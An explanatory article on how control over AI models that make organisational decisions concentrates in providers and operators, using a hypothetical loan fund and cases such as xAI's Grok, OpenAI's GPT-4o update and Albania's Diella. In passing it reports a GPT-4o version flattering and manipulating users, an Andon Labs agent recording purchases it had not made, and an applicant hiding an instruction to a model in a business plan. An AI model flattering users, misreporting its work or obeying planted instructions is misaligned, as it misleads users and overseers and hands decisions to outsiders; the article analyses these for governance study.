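# Power concentration in AI-run organisations: who controls the models and how that control becomes a choke point

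## Organisations that let AI models decide

Power concentration in AI-run organisations is the shift of influence over decisions towards the few people who train, adjust and operate the AI models that make those decisions. An organisation is AI-run when AI models make a substantial share of its decisions, whether formally or in practice. Most of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text. Many now work as agents, using other software to carry out several steps of a task, such as searching a database, changing a record and paying a bill.

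When boards delegate to managers, or voters to representatives, people ask who holds the power afterwards. When an organisation delegates decisions to an AI model, the answer depends on three groups. The provider trains the model and supplies it to others. The operator configures, connects and runs it inside the organisation. The members are the people in whose name the organisation acts and who live with its decisions, whether they are voters, staff, shareholders or citizens. These groups can overlap, as when a bank trains a model for its own use.

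A hypothetical loan fund has 100 members, who have each paid in money and hold one vote. Together they set the lending policy, which covers whom the fund should help and how much risk it should take. Small businesses apply for loans, and an AI model ranks the applications and approves them from the top down until the money for that round runs out. The fund buys access to the model from a provider. The fund's three engineers configure the model, connect it to the fund's records and bank account, and keep it running.

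### Degrees of delegation

A model can have more or less control over a decision, and four levels of control cover most cases. The model may only advise, as when a loan officer reads every application and asks for the model's assessment, which she is free to ignore. It may draw up a shortlist from which people choose. It may decide subject to veto, so that a loan goes ahead unless somebody objects within, say, two days. Or it may both decide and execute, so that the money leaves the account before anyone has checked the decision. The loan fund works this last way.

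The two higher degrees meet the definition of an AI-run organisation, and the lower two can as well, depending on what people do with the output. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define AI delegation as adopting a model's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced thought. By that definition, a loan officer who signs whatever the model suggests has delegated the decision, even if it is formally hers. They acknowledge that evidence for widespread delegation in this strong sense is still limited, because most studies record what people intend or report and few observe what they do.

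Engineers have long graded automation in steps. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, traces this to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a weak agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before each step. Their scale has a gap when applied to organisations, because it measures the role of the user, whom they define as whoever issues the request. In the loan fund the user is an employee, who can have full control of the agent while the 100 members have no say.

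Authority can also vary continuously. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, writes the action an organisation takes as a weighted average:

executed action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently of the AI, and α is the weight given to the AI's recommendation, from 0 (follow the reference) to 1 (follow the AI). Suppose the model would lend a bakery $20,000 and the fund's old scoring rule would lend $10,000. If α is 0.7, the bakery gets $17,000. Dixon wants α to change with the evidence on the model's reliability, and warns against treating the model's stated confidence as a reason to trust it. The formula suits amounts better than yes-or-no choices. It also assumes that the reference process is independent of the model. If the old scoring rule is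 applied only to applications that the model has already let through, the model shapes the outcome even when α is zero.

### Why a shortlist can settle the outcome

Suppose the fund gives up automatic approval and has the model send a shortlist to a committee of members. Sixty businesses apply, the fund has money for eight equal loans, and the model shortlists ten. The model has rejected fifty applicants before any person has read their files, and the committee can turn down only two more. It can choose among 45 groups of eight, out of roughly 2.6 billion possible from all sixty applicants.

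It isn't necessarily improper for a model to narrow the field, since committee members with sixty files and one free evening would want a filter. The filter becomes a problem when someone who can adjust it has a preference. Suppose there is money for one more loan, and the committee, if it saw all the candidates, would rank four of them in the order A, B, C, D. An engineer who wants C to get the money can have the model list only C and D. The committee then compares the two, honestly prefers C and approves it. The engineer needs a fair guess at the committee's preferences, but can do this without having a vote or the power to overrule the committee.

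How a list is presented also matters. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that when reviewers have little time or many cases, human review can become a rubber stamp, because the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. In their view, human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and attention to contest the output. A committee that reads the model's summaries in the model's order, with a suggested verdict under each, is badly placed to do so.

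A shortlist limits the committee's choice less when it is long relative to the number of places, when the committee can call up any rejected file, or when a second method produces a competing list. All of these take time, which the fund hoped to save by using a model.

### How a deciding model is made and run

The engineer who rigged the list could have changed the model's output in several ways, because a model's decisions depend on a series of steps that different people carry out.

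The provider first pretrains the model by running a huge body of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Few can afford this. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) puts the capital behind such models in the order of billions of dollars and describes their training as concentrated among a few actors. The loan fund's engineers and members have no part in pretraining.

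Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a trained model's behaviour using far less material than the original training, such as sample answers and people's ratings of answers. The provider fine-tunes the model before release, which largely determines what it refuses and what it treats as a good answer. An operator can fine-tune it again, for example on ten years of past loan decisions, but most do not. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams that had put agents to work and a survey of people behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Seventy percent relied on off-the-shelf models without tuning the weights, and 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release.

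Operators instead write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. A provider may add instructions of its own. Among the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 79 percent relied on prompts that people construct by hand. In the loan fund, an engineer uses the system prompt to turn the members' policy into working rules. When the members vote to favour young businesses, the engineer has to decide whether "young" means under two years old or under five, and that choice changes the ranking for every applicant.

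The model's weights contain nothing about this month's applicants, so for each decision a program fetches the application, the accounts, a credit report and perhaps some earlier cases, and adds them to the model's input. The operator chooses the sources and how much of each to include. Applicants supply some of the records, and so do members if the fund lets them comment on applications.

The operator sets the degree of delegation through the model's tools and permissions. To make a payment, a language model produces a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks whether the model has permission and then makes the transfer. A model that may only write to the committee's inbox draws up a shortlist, but the same model with access to the bank account makes the decision and carries it out. One of the three engineers could grant that access in an afternoon without altering the model,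 and without asking the members unless the fund's rules require it.

Somebody also has to host the model, meaning run it on computers. The provider of a closed model, or a cloud company under contract to it, hosts the model, so the fund's applications go to that company's machines and back. An operator can host an open-weight model itself, because others can download and run the weights. Only three of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, for particular reasons such as the cost of very heavy use or rules against sharing sensitive data.

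Finally, the provider releases new versions of the model and withdraws old ones, while the operator can choose when to switch only as long as the old version is available. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests come to fit the behaviour of one model, so a newer and more capable one can break a working system, and some teams keep old versions running alongside new ones for this reason. In the loan fund, a new version could put different businesses at the top of the list even if neither the members nor the engineers had changed the policy.

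The members can vote on the policy, approve the budget and dismiss the engineers, but the provider and the operator control the steps that turn the policy into decisions.

### Decentralised autonomous organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, were designed to give members more direct control over what the software does. Anyone who holds a DAO's governance tokens can vote on proposals, such as changing a fee or spending from the common treasury, and programs on a blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers so that no single party can secretly rewrite it) carry out the rules. As Balietti and colleagues explain, the usual rule is one token, one vote, so influence follows holdings, and a holder who does not want to follow every proposal can delegate her votes to another address, whose owner then votes with them. Many DAOs vote off the blockchain, on platforms such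 as Snapshot, because that is cheaper, but the result then takes effect only if somebody carries it out. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes "optimistic governance", which some DAOs use, where a proposal passes unless enough holders object. This saves effort but lets contentious proposals through with little scrutiny. The word "autonomous" refers to the programs and to members' freedom to act without permission, so a DAO is an AI-run organisation only if AI models make or settle a substantial share of its decisions.

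### How far delegation has gone

The most concrete cases come from companies. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, uses a network of agents to run three small digital businesses it bought, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Amazon tested a system that reassigns warehouse workers to new tasks every three minutes. According to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*, several managers asked technicians to switch it off because it ignored differences between workers. Amazon attributes the complaint to a few managers early in the trial. Outside business, Albania named an AI system minister for public procurement in 2025, and some DAOs let token-holders delegate their votes to AI models.

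Large firms are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, covered 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The figures are self-reported, and the survey counts any system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself as an agent, whether or not it makes important decisions such as who gets a loan. Use is also low within each function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down the responses from organisations of all sizes: 12 percent report scaling agents in IT, the highest share for any function, 10 percent in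 software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing.

Wholly AI-run organisations are still rare, and the known attempts are small. In the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied, 68 percent of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and teams had given up some capability to keep control. These figures date from 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed rates. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the scales for grading autonomy, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but its source for this dates from 2025.

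Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of shops and cafés, would dispute that. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson told a Fortune editor at a conference that its businesses have no human decision-makers. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) describes how an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers at the company's San Francisco shop. The results so far are uneven. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays an account that the agent at Andon's Stockholm café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When some 25 Fortune journalists gave another of the company's agents dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought that it had not bought. By Skyfall's own figures, one of its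 businesses has more than doubled its monthly revenue, one is still about 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. People also keep some control over these ventures. Skyfall's owner still approves the most important decisions, and Andon Labs itself employs the two workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay.

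## What it means to control a model that decides

Someone controls a model that makes an organisation's decisions if they can deliberately change what it will decide without needing the consent of the others concerned. An engineer at the loan fund who can rewrite the model's instructions without anyone's approval has control even if she never does so. For the change to be deliberate, she must be able to pick a direction, such as more loans to bakeries, and expect the decisions to change that way. If two colleagues have to approve every edit, the three of them share control.

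Control comes in degrees. Someone who can put a chosen loan applicant at the top of the list has more control than someone who can only make the model slightly stricter with everyone. A change that nobody detects for a year matters more than one that a colleague reverses within the hour. People outside the organisation can also have some control. An applicant who hides an instruction to the model in her business plan, and gets her loan because the model follows it, has controlled one decision.

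### Ownership, accountability, oversight and influence

The loan fund's members own the fund, and the provider's shareholders own the company that trained the model. The engineers may own no part of either, but they can change tomorrow's ranking and the owners can't. Owners can gain control by using their rights, such as dismissing an engineer or ending a contract, but first they have to know that something is wrong and then agree on what to do.

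Someone can also be accountable for a decision without controlling it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, defines accountability as an obligation to give an account of one's conduct to a forum that can question and evaluate it, and authority as permission to commit the organisation. Hill describes how a person can have both and still know little about what they approve. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive signs. By then the analyst's doubts and assumptions may have dropped out, though nobody made an obvious error. Hill offers this as a theory and does not test it. An engineer who chose which doubts the summary left out would have controlled the decision, but the executive would still be accountable for it.

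Oversight is the ability to see what a model does and to object. An auditor who reads each month's loans and reports to the members has oversight but can't change a loan. If the auditor can also suspend the model, he has narrow control, since he can stop a loan to a printing firm but can't redirect the money to a bakery.

Many things influence a model's decisions without anyone intending it. The text in its training data, the habits of the people who rated its answers and the order in which a database returns records can all affect whether it approves a loan. This influence becomes control once somebody discovers it and can adjust it to suit a purpose.

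### Formal and real authority

Economists described the gap between the right to decide and the power to decide long before language models existed. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss and her subordinate have to choose among several projects. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so a person who cannot tell them apart would rather do nothing than guess. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. The boss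 always has the right to decide, but the subordinate has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the loan fund's members take the boss's place and the model makes the proposals. If the members know enough to judge one application in twenty themselves, and the model produces a usable assessment of nine in ten, its proposal prevails in about 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.9), even though the members could overrule it every time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and organisations often adopt a model because they have too many cases and too little time.

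Part of this argument doesn't apply well to software. A boss who checks more gets her way more often, but her subordinate then makes less effort to find good projects, because she will probably overrule him. This gives her a reason to leave him some real authority. A model doesn't make less effort when somebody may check its output, so the main drawback of checking is the time it takes reviewers.

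The subordinate also has interests, which he pursues through his proposals. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that a system that draws up the options, as the fund's shortlisting model did, can acquire real authority. But to find who gains from that authority, one has to look for the people who can change the proposals. In the loan fund, they are the engineers and the provider's staff, whose names appear on none of the decisions.

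In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), the company law scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche made a related argument against predictions that technology would replace boards of directors or greatly reduce their role. The fallacy in the title is comparing fallible people with supposedly perfect machines. People still select and control the technology, so the conflicts of interest that corporate governance exists to manage move to those people. A chief executive who would once have pressed the finance director for a flattering report could instead choose the software that writes it, or have someone adjust its settings.

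Automation can still make an organisation more honest. A fund with twelve loan officers has twelve people whom an applicant could bribe, and a model that applies one rule to everybody removes those opportunities. But any of the three engineers can affect every loan, whereas a corrupt loan officer could affect only the loans she handled. The members are therefore better off only if they can monitor the engineers well enough to offset this greater influence.

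### Where someone can change the decisions

A control point is a place where someone can change what a model decides. The table lists the main ones, with approximate times, for an organisation like the loan fund, which uses a closed model and has a small staff to run it.

| Control point | What a change can do | Who holds it | How fast it takes effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shift the model's judgement on every kind of case, for every customer | Provider; also the operator, if it fine-tunes the model or hosts an open-weight one | Days to months of training, then the next release | Provider's testers; operators who rerun old cases |
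| Provider's standing instructions | Add or forbid topics, preferences or a tone for all customers | Provider's staff | Minutes | Users, if the answers turn odd; operators often cannot read these instructions |
| Operator's system prompt | Redefine a criterion, such as "young business" | The fund's engineers | The next application | Other engineers, if they keep a history of edits |
| Data | Make one applicant look better or worse | Engineers, credit agencies, and applicants for their own files | The next decision | Anyone who compares the model's input with the original records |
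| Programs around the model | Drop, reorder or cut short the model's list | Engineers | The next round | Anyone who compares the model's output with the final list |
| Tools and permissions | Turn advice into payments, or payments back into advice | Engineers; the bank | Minutes | The bank or the treasurer, once money moves |
| Choice of version | Replace the whole pattern of decisions at once | Provider; operator, while the old version is available | The moment of the switch | Anyone who runs the same cases on both versions |
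| Off switch | Stop the decisions, without choosing different ones | Engineers, provider, host | Immediately | Everybody |

Changes to the system prompt, the data and the surrounding programs take effect quickly, and only someone with access to the fund's systems is likely to detect them. The off switch is almost the only control the members can see, and the provider can use it too, so the fund depends on the provider. The weights take the longest to change and are the hardest to inspect, so someone who trains them might be able to hide a loyalty in them that ordinary tests miss.

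### One line in the loan fund

The members voted to favour young businesses, so an engineer instructed the model, in its system prompt, to add ten points to the score of any business less than five years old. With money left for two loans in the current round and four applicants close to the cut-off, she changes the age limit from five years to two.

| Applicant | Years in business | Score without bonus | Score if "young" means under five | Score if "young" means under two |
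|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 4 | 71 | 81 | 71 |
| Café | 3 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Cycle shop | 1 | 68 | 78 | 78 |
| Printing firm | 12 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The bakery and the café get the loans under the old line, while the cycle shop and the printing firm get them under the new one. A policy of helping young businesses now results in a loan to the oldest of the four applicants, because the stricter definition took the bonus away from two of its rivals. The engineer has a motive if her brother owns the printing firm, but she can defend the change by saying that two years is a reasonable reading of "young".

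The edit takes a few seconds, and the payments follow without further review. The members see a list of borrowers that includes a one-year-old cycle shop, which seems to fit their policy. The bakery learns only that its application failed. The other two engineers could spot the change by comparing versions of the prompt or rerunning last month's applications, but they have no reason to do either unless the fund requires someone to approve such edits. A real language model would apply a points rule less exactly than this, so the engineer would have to test her new wording on old applications first, which she also has the access to do.

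The members had formal authority over the meaning of "young" the whole time. They never used it, and so the engineer decided the matter.

### Limits that the provider's training sets

The provider's training can also limit what an operator's instructions achieve. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tries to measure how much room this leaves the operator. He or she describes three levels of control: the provider sets the model's values in training, the organisation configures prompts and workflows, and the user asks questions and applies judgement. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that an organisation can obtain through the lower two levels. Park argues that prompts can shift the model's recommendations within this range, but only a change in the model itself can widen it.

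To define the set, Park starts from p₀, the probabilities with which the model recommends each option when the question is neutral. Other wordings of the same case produce other probabilities, p. The feasible set contains every p that lies close enough to the starting point:

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. κ is a budget for deviation, which Park attributes mainly to the provider's training and policies. With two options, suppose the model picks B with probability p₀ under neutral wording, and p₀ is above one half. To bring B down to even odds, the budget must be at least

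κ ≥ ½ ln(1 / [4p₀(1 − p₀)])

This comes to 0.51 when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The more strongly a model initially prefers B, the more room an organisation needs to reverse that preference. Nobody outside the provider can observe κ, and Park doubts that it can be recovered even from published training details. The experiments therefore look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

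Park wrote 20 business dilemmas about matters such as physical safety, honesty and privacy. In one, a food company's tests show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can continue production and monitor the levels (option A), or halt production and find the source (option B). In each dilemma, option B fits the values that providers train for, while option A serves another legitimate business aim. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and a threat from competitors. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1. One Llama version was from before the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions and adopt the provider's values, and the other was from after it. The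 two versions share an architecture, so differences between them show the effect of that training.

The earlier Llama leaned towards B, or was evenly split, in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its preference in 20 of 30 cases. The later Llama did so in 19 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its preference in only 5 of 57 cases. GPT and Claude chose B every time under neutral wording. Pressure reversed GPT's preference in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one, but never on physical safety or honesty. The two differed most on harm to third parties, where pressure reversed GPT's preference in 78 percent of cases and Claude's in 11 percent. An organisation that chooses between these providers is therefore also choosing which trade-offs it can still press the model to decide differently.

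In a second experiment, the two Llamas ranked five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers and the later version in 28 percent, while the share putting customers first rose from 8 to 42 percent. The training did little to even out the priorities. Park's measure of distance from equal weighting, where zero means perfectly equal, fell only from 0.316 to 0.300.

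Park concludes that better prompting can't solve this problem, but the experiments don't establish that. The prompts were deliberately simple. They described a pressure on the company and asked what it should do, and none included an instruction that the organisation had already settled its priorities and wanted a recommendation based on them. A direct instruction like that, such as the loan fund's definition of "young", might well move a model further. Some of the earlier Llama's 20 reversals may also be noise, because a model that is truly indifferent between A and B will show a majority for A in more than 40 percent of fresh batches of 50 answers, even with no pressure. The rigidity of the trained models is harder to explain away, at least for the small models that Park tested.

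Park notes that an operator that runs into such a limit can accept it, change providers or take the decision back from the model. The operator can sometimes also move the disputed rule out of the model, for example by having an ordinary program add the ten points for young businesses after the model has scored the applications. The limits can also protect members, because training that makes a model resist making a dishonest recommendation obstructs a crooked engineer as well as an honest one with an unusual policy.

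The provider therefore has a kind of control that the operator lacks, though not every effect of training counts as control. The later Llama ranks customers above shareholders, but Park's data can't show whether Meta intended that ranking or whether it was a by-product of training for something else.

### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The replies stopped within about a day. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing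 the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

If this account is right, the person had control in the full sense, because they changed the model's output on purpose, at a single control point, without the consent of the company or its users. But the account comes from xAI, which did not name the person. X's users noticed the change because the bot inserted the topic into conversations about other things. They would have been less likely to notice an instruction that tilted a comparison between two suppliers, because it would not have produced absurd answers for them to share.

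An incident two months later fits the definition less well. On 7 July, by xAI's account, an update to the code behind the bot mistakenly restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The update was active for 16 hours, during which Grok echoed extremist posts and praised Hitler in some replies. xAI apologised, removed the old code and said it would publish the new prompt. Its engineers had changed the bot's instructions, but on this account none of them had chosen the result. The safeguards xAI promised in May did not prevent the incident, perhaps because they were designed to stop employees from deliberately editing the prompt.

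### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

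OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes in training. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and this seems to have weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

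Nobody at OpenAI had intended this result, so the update's effect on users was influence without control, on a far larger scale than the altered prompt at xAI. OpenAI did control the model, and it used two control points to undo the damage. Late on 27 April it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst effects. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A company that relied on ChatGPT for advice that weekend would have received more agreeable advice without changing anything itself, and it could not have ordered the repair.

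### Diella, a minister run by an agency

In Albania, the title of minister, the accountability and the control belong to different parties. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence" and gave it a role in public procurement. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026), Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. AKSHI, the state's National Agency for the Information Society, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

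Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that Diella is a software platform without legal personality, that it cannot act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet. When the state uses AI for a task, the body or official to whom the law assigns that task remains responsible. The decrees remain in force, although two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për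 ministren virtuale* (2026). The government has kept using the title. A week after the court published its reasons, 24 Ore's *Më pak burokraci* still called Diella a virtual minister when it covered a video message in which Diella presented a procurement reform.

The ruling establishes who must answer for Diella's actions, but AKSHI's staff are in a position to change Diella's instructions, data and permissions. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of rigging the agency's own tenders as part of a criminal group. A court placed both under house arrest in December 2025 (Tirana Times, *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe*, 2025). By October 2026 Karçanaj had to report to the prosecutors twice a month (Gazeta Shqip, *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*). The accusations remain unproven,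 and none of the accused had been indicted as of August 2026 (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

No evidence shows that anyone misused Diella itself. IntelliNews reported that its development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no sign in September 2026 that the platform had played a part in any irregularity. There may have been no opportunity to misuse it. The head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been completed. In September 2026, Diella held the title of minister, but the government had not yet defined its role in awarding contracts.

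If Diella does come to assess bids, someone who altered its code or training data could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace, Kayser-Bril warns in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. This is conjecture, since the government has not published how the system works, and good records of every change would make such tampering less likely. But the conflict of interest that Enriques and Zetzsche describe would exist from the first day Diella assessed bids. It would depend on an agency whose former leaders are accused of corrupting tenders, the problem Rama introduced it to remedy.

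### Can anyone control a model that nobody can fully predict?

Even the engineers who train a large model can't predict how it will answer every question, and GPT-4o's flattery of users surprised OpenAI. One could conclude that nobody controls such a model and that talk of its makers' power is misplaced.

Someone controls a model if they can move its decisions in a direction they choose, even if they can't fully predict them. They can do this by changing the odds. Suppose the printing firm would win a loan in two rounds out of ten under the old prompt and in seven out of ten under the new one. The engineer can't promise her brother a loan next month, but the new prompt makes one much more likely. Park's two Llamas are a real example of such a shift. Across the 20 dilemmas, the average probability of choosing the option that fits providers' values rose from 0.49 before the later training to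 0.89 after it, although nobody could have predicted each answer.

Some control points don't depend on the model's judgement. If an engineer removes the model's permission to make payments, the payments stop, whatever the model recommends. The same is true of a program that cuts a list off after ten names, and of an off switch.

The objection has more force against claims of precise or secret control. When OpenAI adjusted its training rewards, the model began flattering users, and whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 probably did not want the bot to raise South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Side effects like these can defeat a manipulator's purpose or expose it, and they are more likely when someone changes a model's training or gives it a loosely worded instruction than when someone changes its permissions. But an engineer whom the members catch favouring her brother can also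 blame the model's unpredictability. According to Radio Nacional, Albania's Constitutional Court addressed that excuse in its ruling on Diella, saying that officials may not use the technology to justify avoiding responsibility.

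## When control becomes a choke point

An engineer who can rewrite the loan fund's system prompt has control, but she may have little power. If the members could dismiss her and have a colleague restore the old prompt within hours, she could do some harm but demand almost nothing. She would have far more power if lending stopped without her and nobody else could restart it for six weeks.

A choke point is a control point that decisions must pass through, that few people hold, and that the organisation cannot replace in time. Its holders can block decisions, or threaten to block them to get the decisions they want. For example, if only one engineer can turn the model back on after a stoppage, she can refuse to do so until her brother is given a loan.

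### Why all three conditions are needed

One of the fund's engineers maintains an old program that draws charts for the annual report. Nobody else understands it, and rewriting it would take a year. If she switches it off, the report appears without charts, but the loans go out as usual because no decision depends on the program.

The payment system is different, because every loan passes through it and the fund would need a month to replace it. But suppose any of the 100 members can log in and release a payment that the model has approved. Then no single member can exploit that control, because if an engineer refuses to release a payment, another member can do it.

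The fund might also send every application through one company's model, while keeping a second company's model that it tested last week and can start using tomorrow. The first company can then stop the fund's lending for a day, but it has no further power over the fund, because the fund can switch to the second model.

Control over a decision is best measured by the size of the smallest group that can block it by refusing to act, which can be smaller than the number of people with access. If any one of ten people can release a payment, blocking it requires all ten to refuse. When all ten must sign, any one can block it, so a fund that adds signatories to prevent fraud also adds people who can stop its payments. Letting any two of the ten sign avoids both problems fairly well, because nobody can pay out money alone and blocking a payment takes nine refusals.

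Whether a replacement arrives in time depends on how long the decisions can wait. A fund that lends once a month has nearly a month to react if its model stops the day after it lends, while a bank that uses the same model to block stolen cards has seconds. The provider may therefore hold a choke point over the bank but not the fund, even if their contracts are identical.

### Power as the other side's dependence

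These conditions follow from the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to calling somebody powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relation between two parties, each a person or a group.

In his terms, the loan fund depends on its provider if it has goals that the provider can help or hinder. The fund's dependence rises with how much it cares about those goals and falls with how easily it can achieve them elsewhere, taking into account what the alternatives would cost. Emerson left open exactly how these two factors combine. He defined the provider's power as the amount of resistance from the fund that the provider could overcome, and set it equal to the fund's dependence:

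power of provider over fund = dependence of fund on provider

The fund's goal is to make loans, and the provider can obstruct that goal if the fund's decisions must pass through the provider's model. If the fund can't find a replacement in time, it has no other acceptable way to reach the goal. A fund that can turn to many independent providers doesn't depend much on any one of them, but if those providers agree to act together, they become a single party and the fund loses its alternatives.

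The provider also depends on the fund for its fees, which gives the fund some power over the provider. Emerson calls the difference between the two parties' power the power advantage. A small fund that pays a large provider a few thousand dollars a month is at a severe disadvantage, but a government department that buys on a huge scale may not be.

Emerson lists four changes that reduce an imbalance of power. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one provides, as the fund would if it went back to deciding its most urgent loans by hand. It can find other sources. It can give the stronger party a reason to value the relationship, perhaps by becoming a customer whose name the provider likes to advertise. Or it can deny the stronger party alternatives by joining with others, as a hundred small funds might if they bargained together.

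He separates these from what he calls cost reduction, where the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. If the provider's model favours established firms, the members might persuade themselves that they never much wanted to help young ones. They would feel better about the arrangement but remain just as exposed to the provider's next demand.

Emerson's theory became a foundation for research on how organisations deal with each other. Scott and Davis describe how the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer applied it to whole organisations, and they point out that an organisation's power varies from one partner to another. For example, the loan fund has almost no power over its provider but a good deal over a bakery that can't borrow anywhere else.

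### Why some departments gain power

Choke points also form inside organisations. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) attributes a department's power to a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central it is. In this theory, the combination gives the department control over things that other departments need to do their work.

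Centrality corresponds roughly to the condition that decisions must pass through a control point, and difficulty of substitution covers both few holders and the lack of a timely replacement. Coping with uncertainty is not part of the definition of a choke point, because someone who holds a payment key can block every loan without resolving any uncertainty. But it helps explain how a choke point can grow. When a new version of the model reorders the list of applicants and only the engineers can explain why, the staff will bring them the next puzzle too, and the engineers will soon be part of every decision.

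*Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974) reported a test of the theory in small breweries and then packaging factories, using data collected by several methods. These firms all had the same easily understood set of departments. Hickson later called the results clear and easy to explain (*Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, 1989). The firms' similarity made their departments easy to compare, but it gives little assurance that the theory holds in other kinds of organisation.

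The later evidence is weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. In this version, how much power a department gains from its qualities depends on whether it controls something others need. This fits the charts program, whose maintainer was irreplaceable but had no power because nobody needed the charts.

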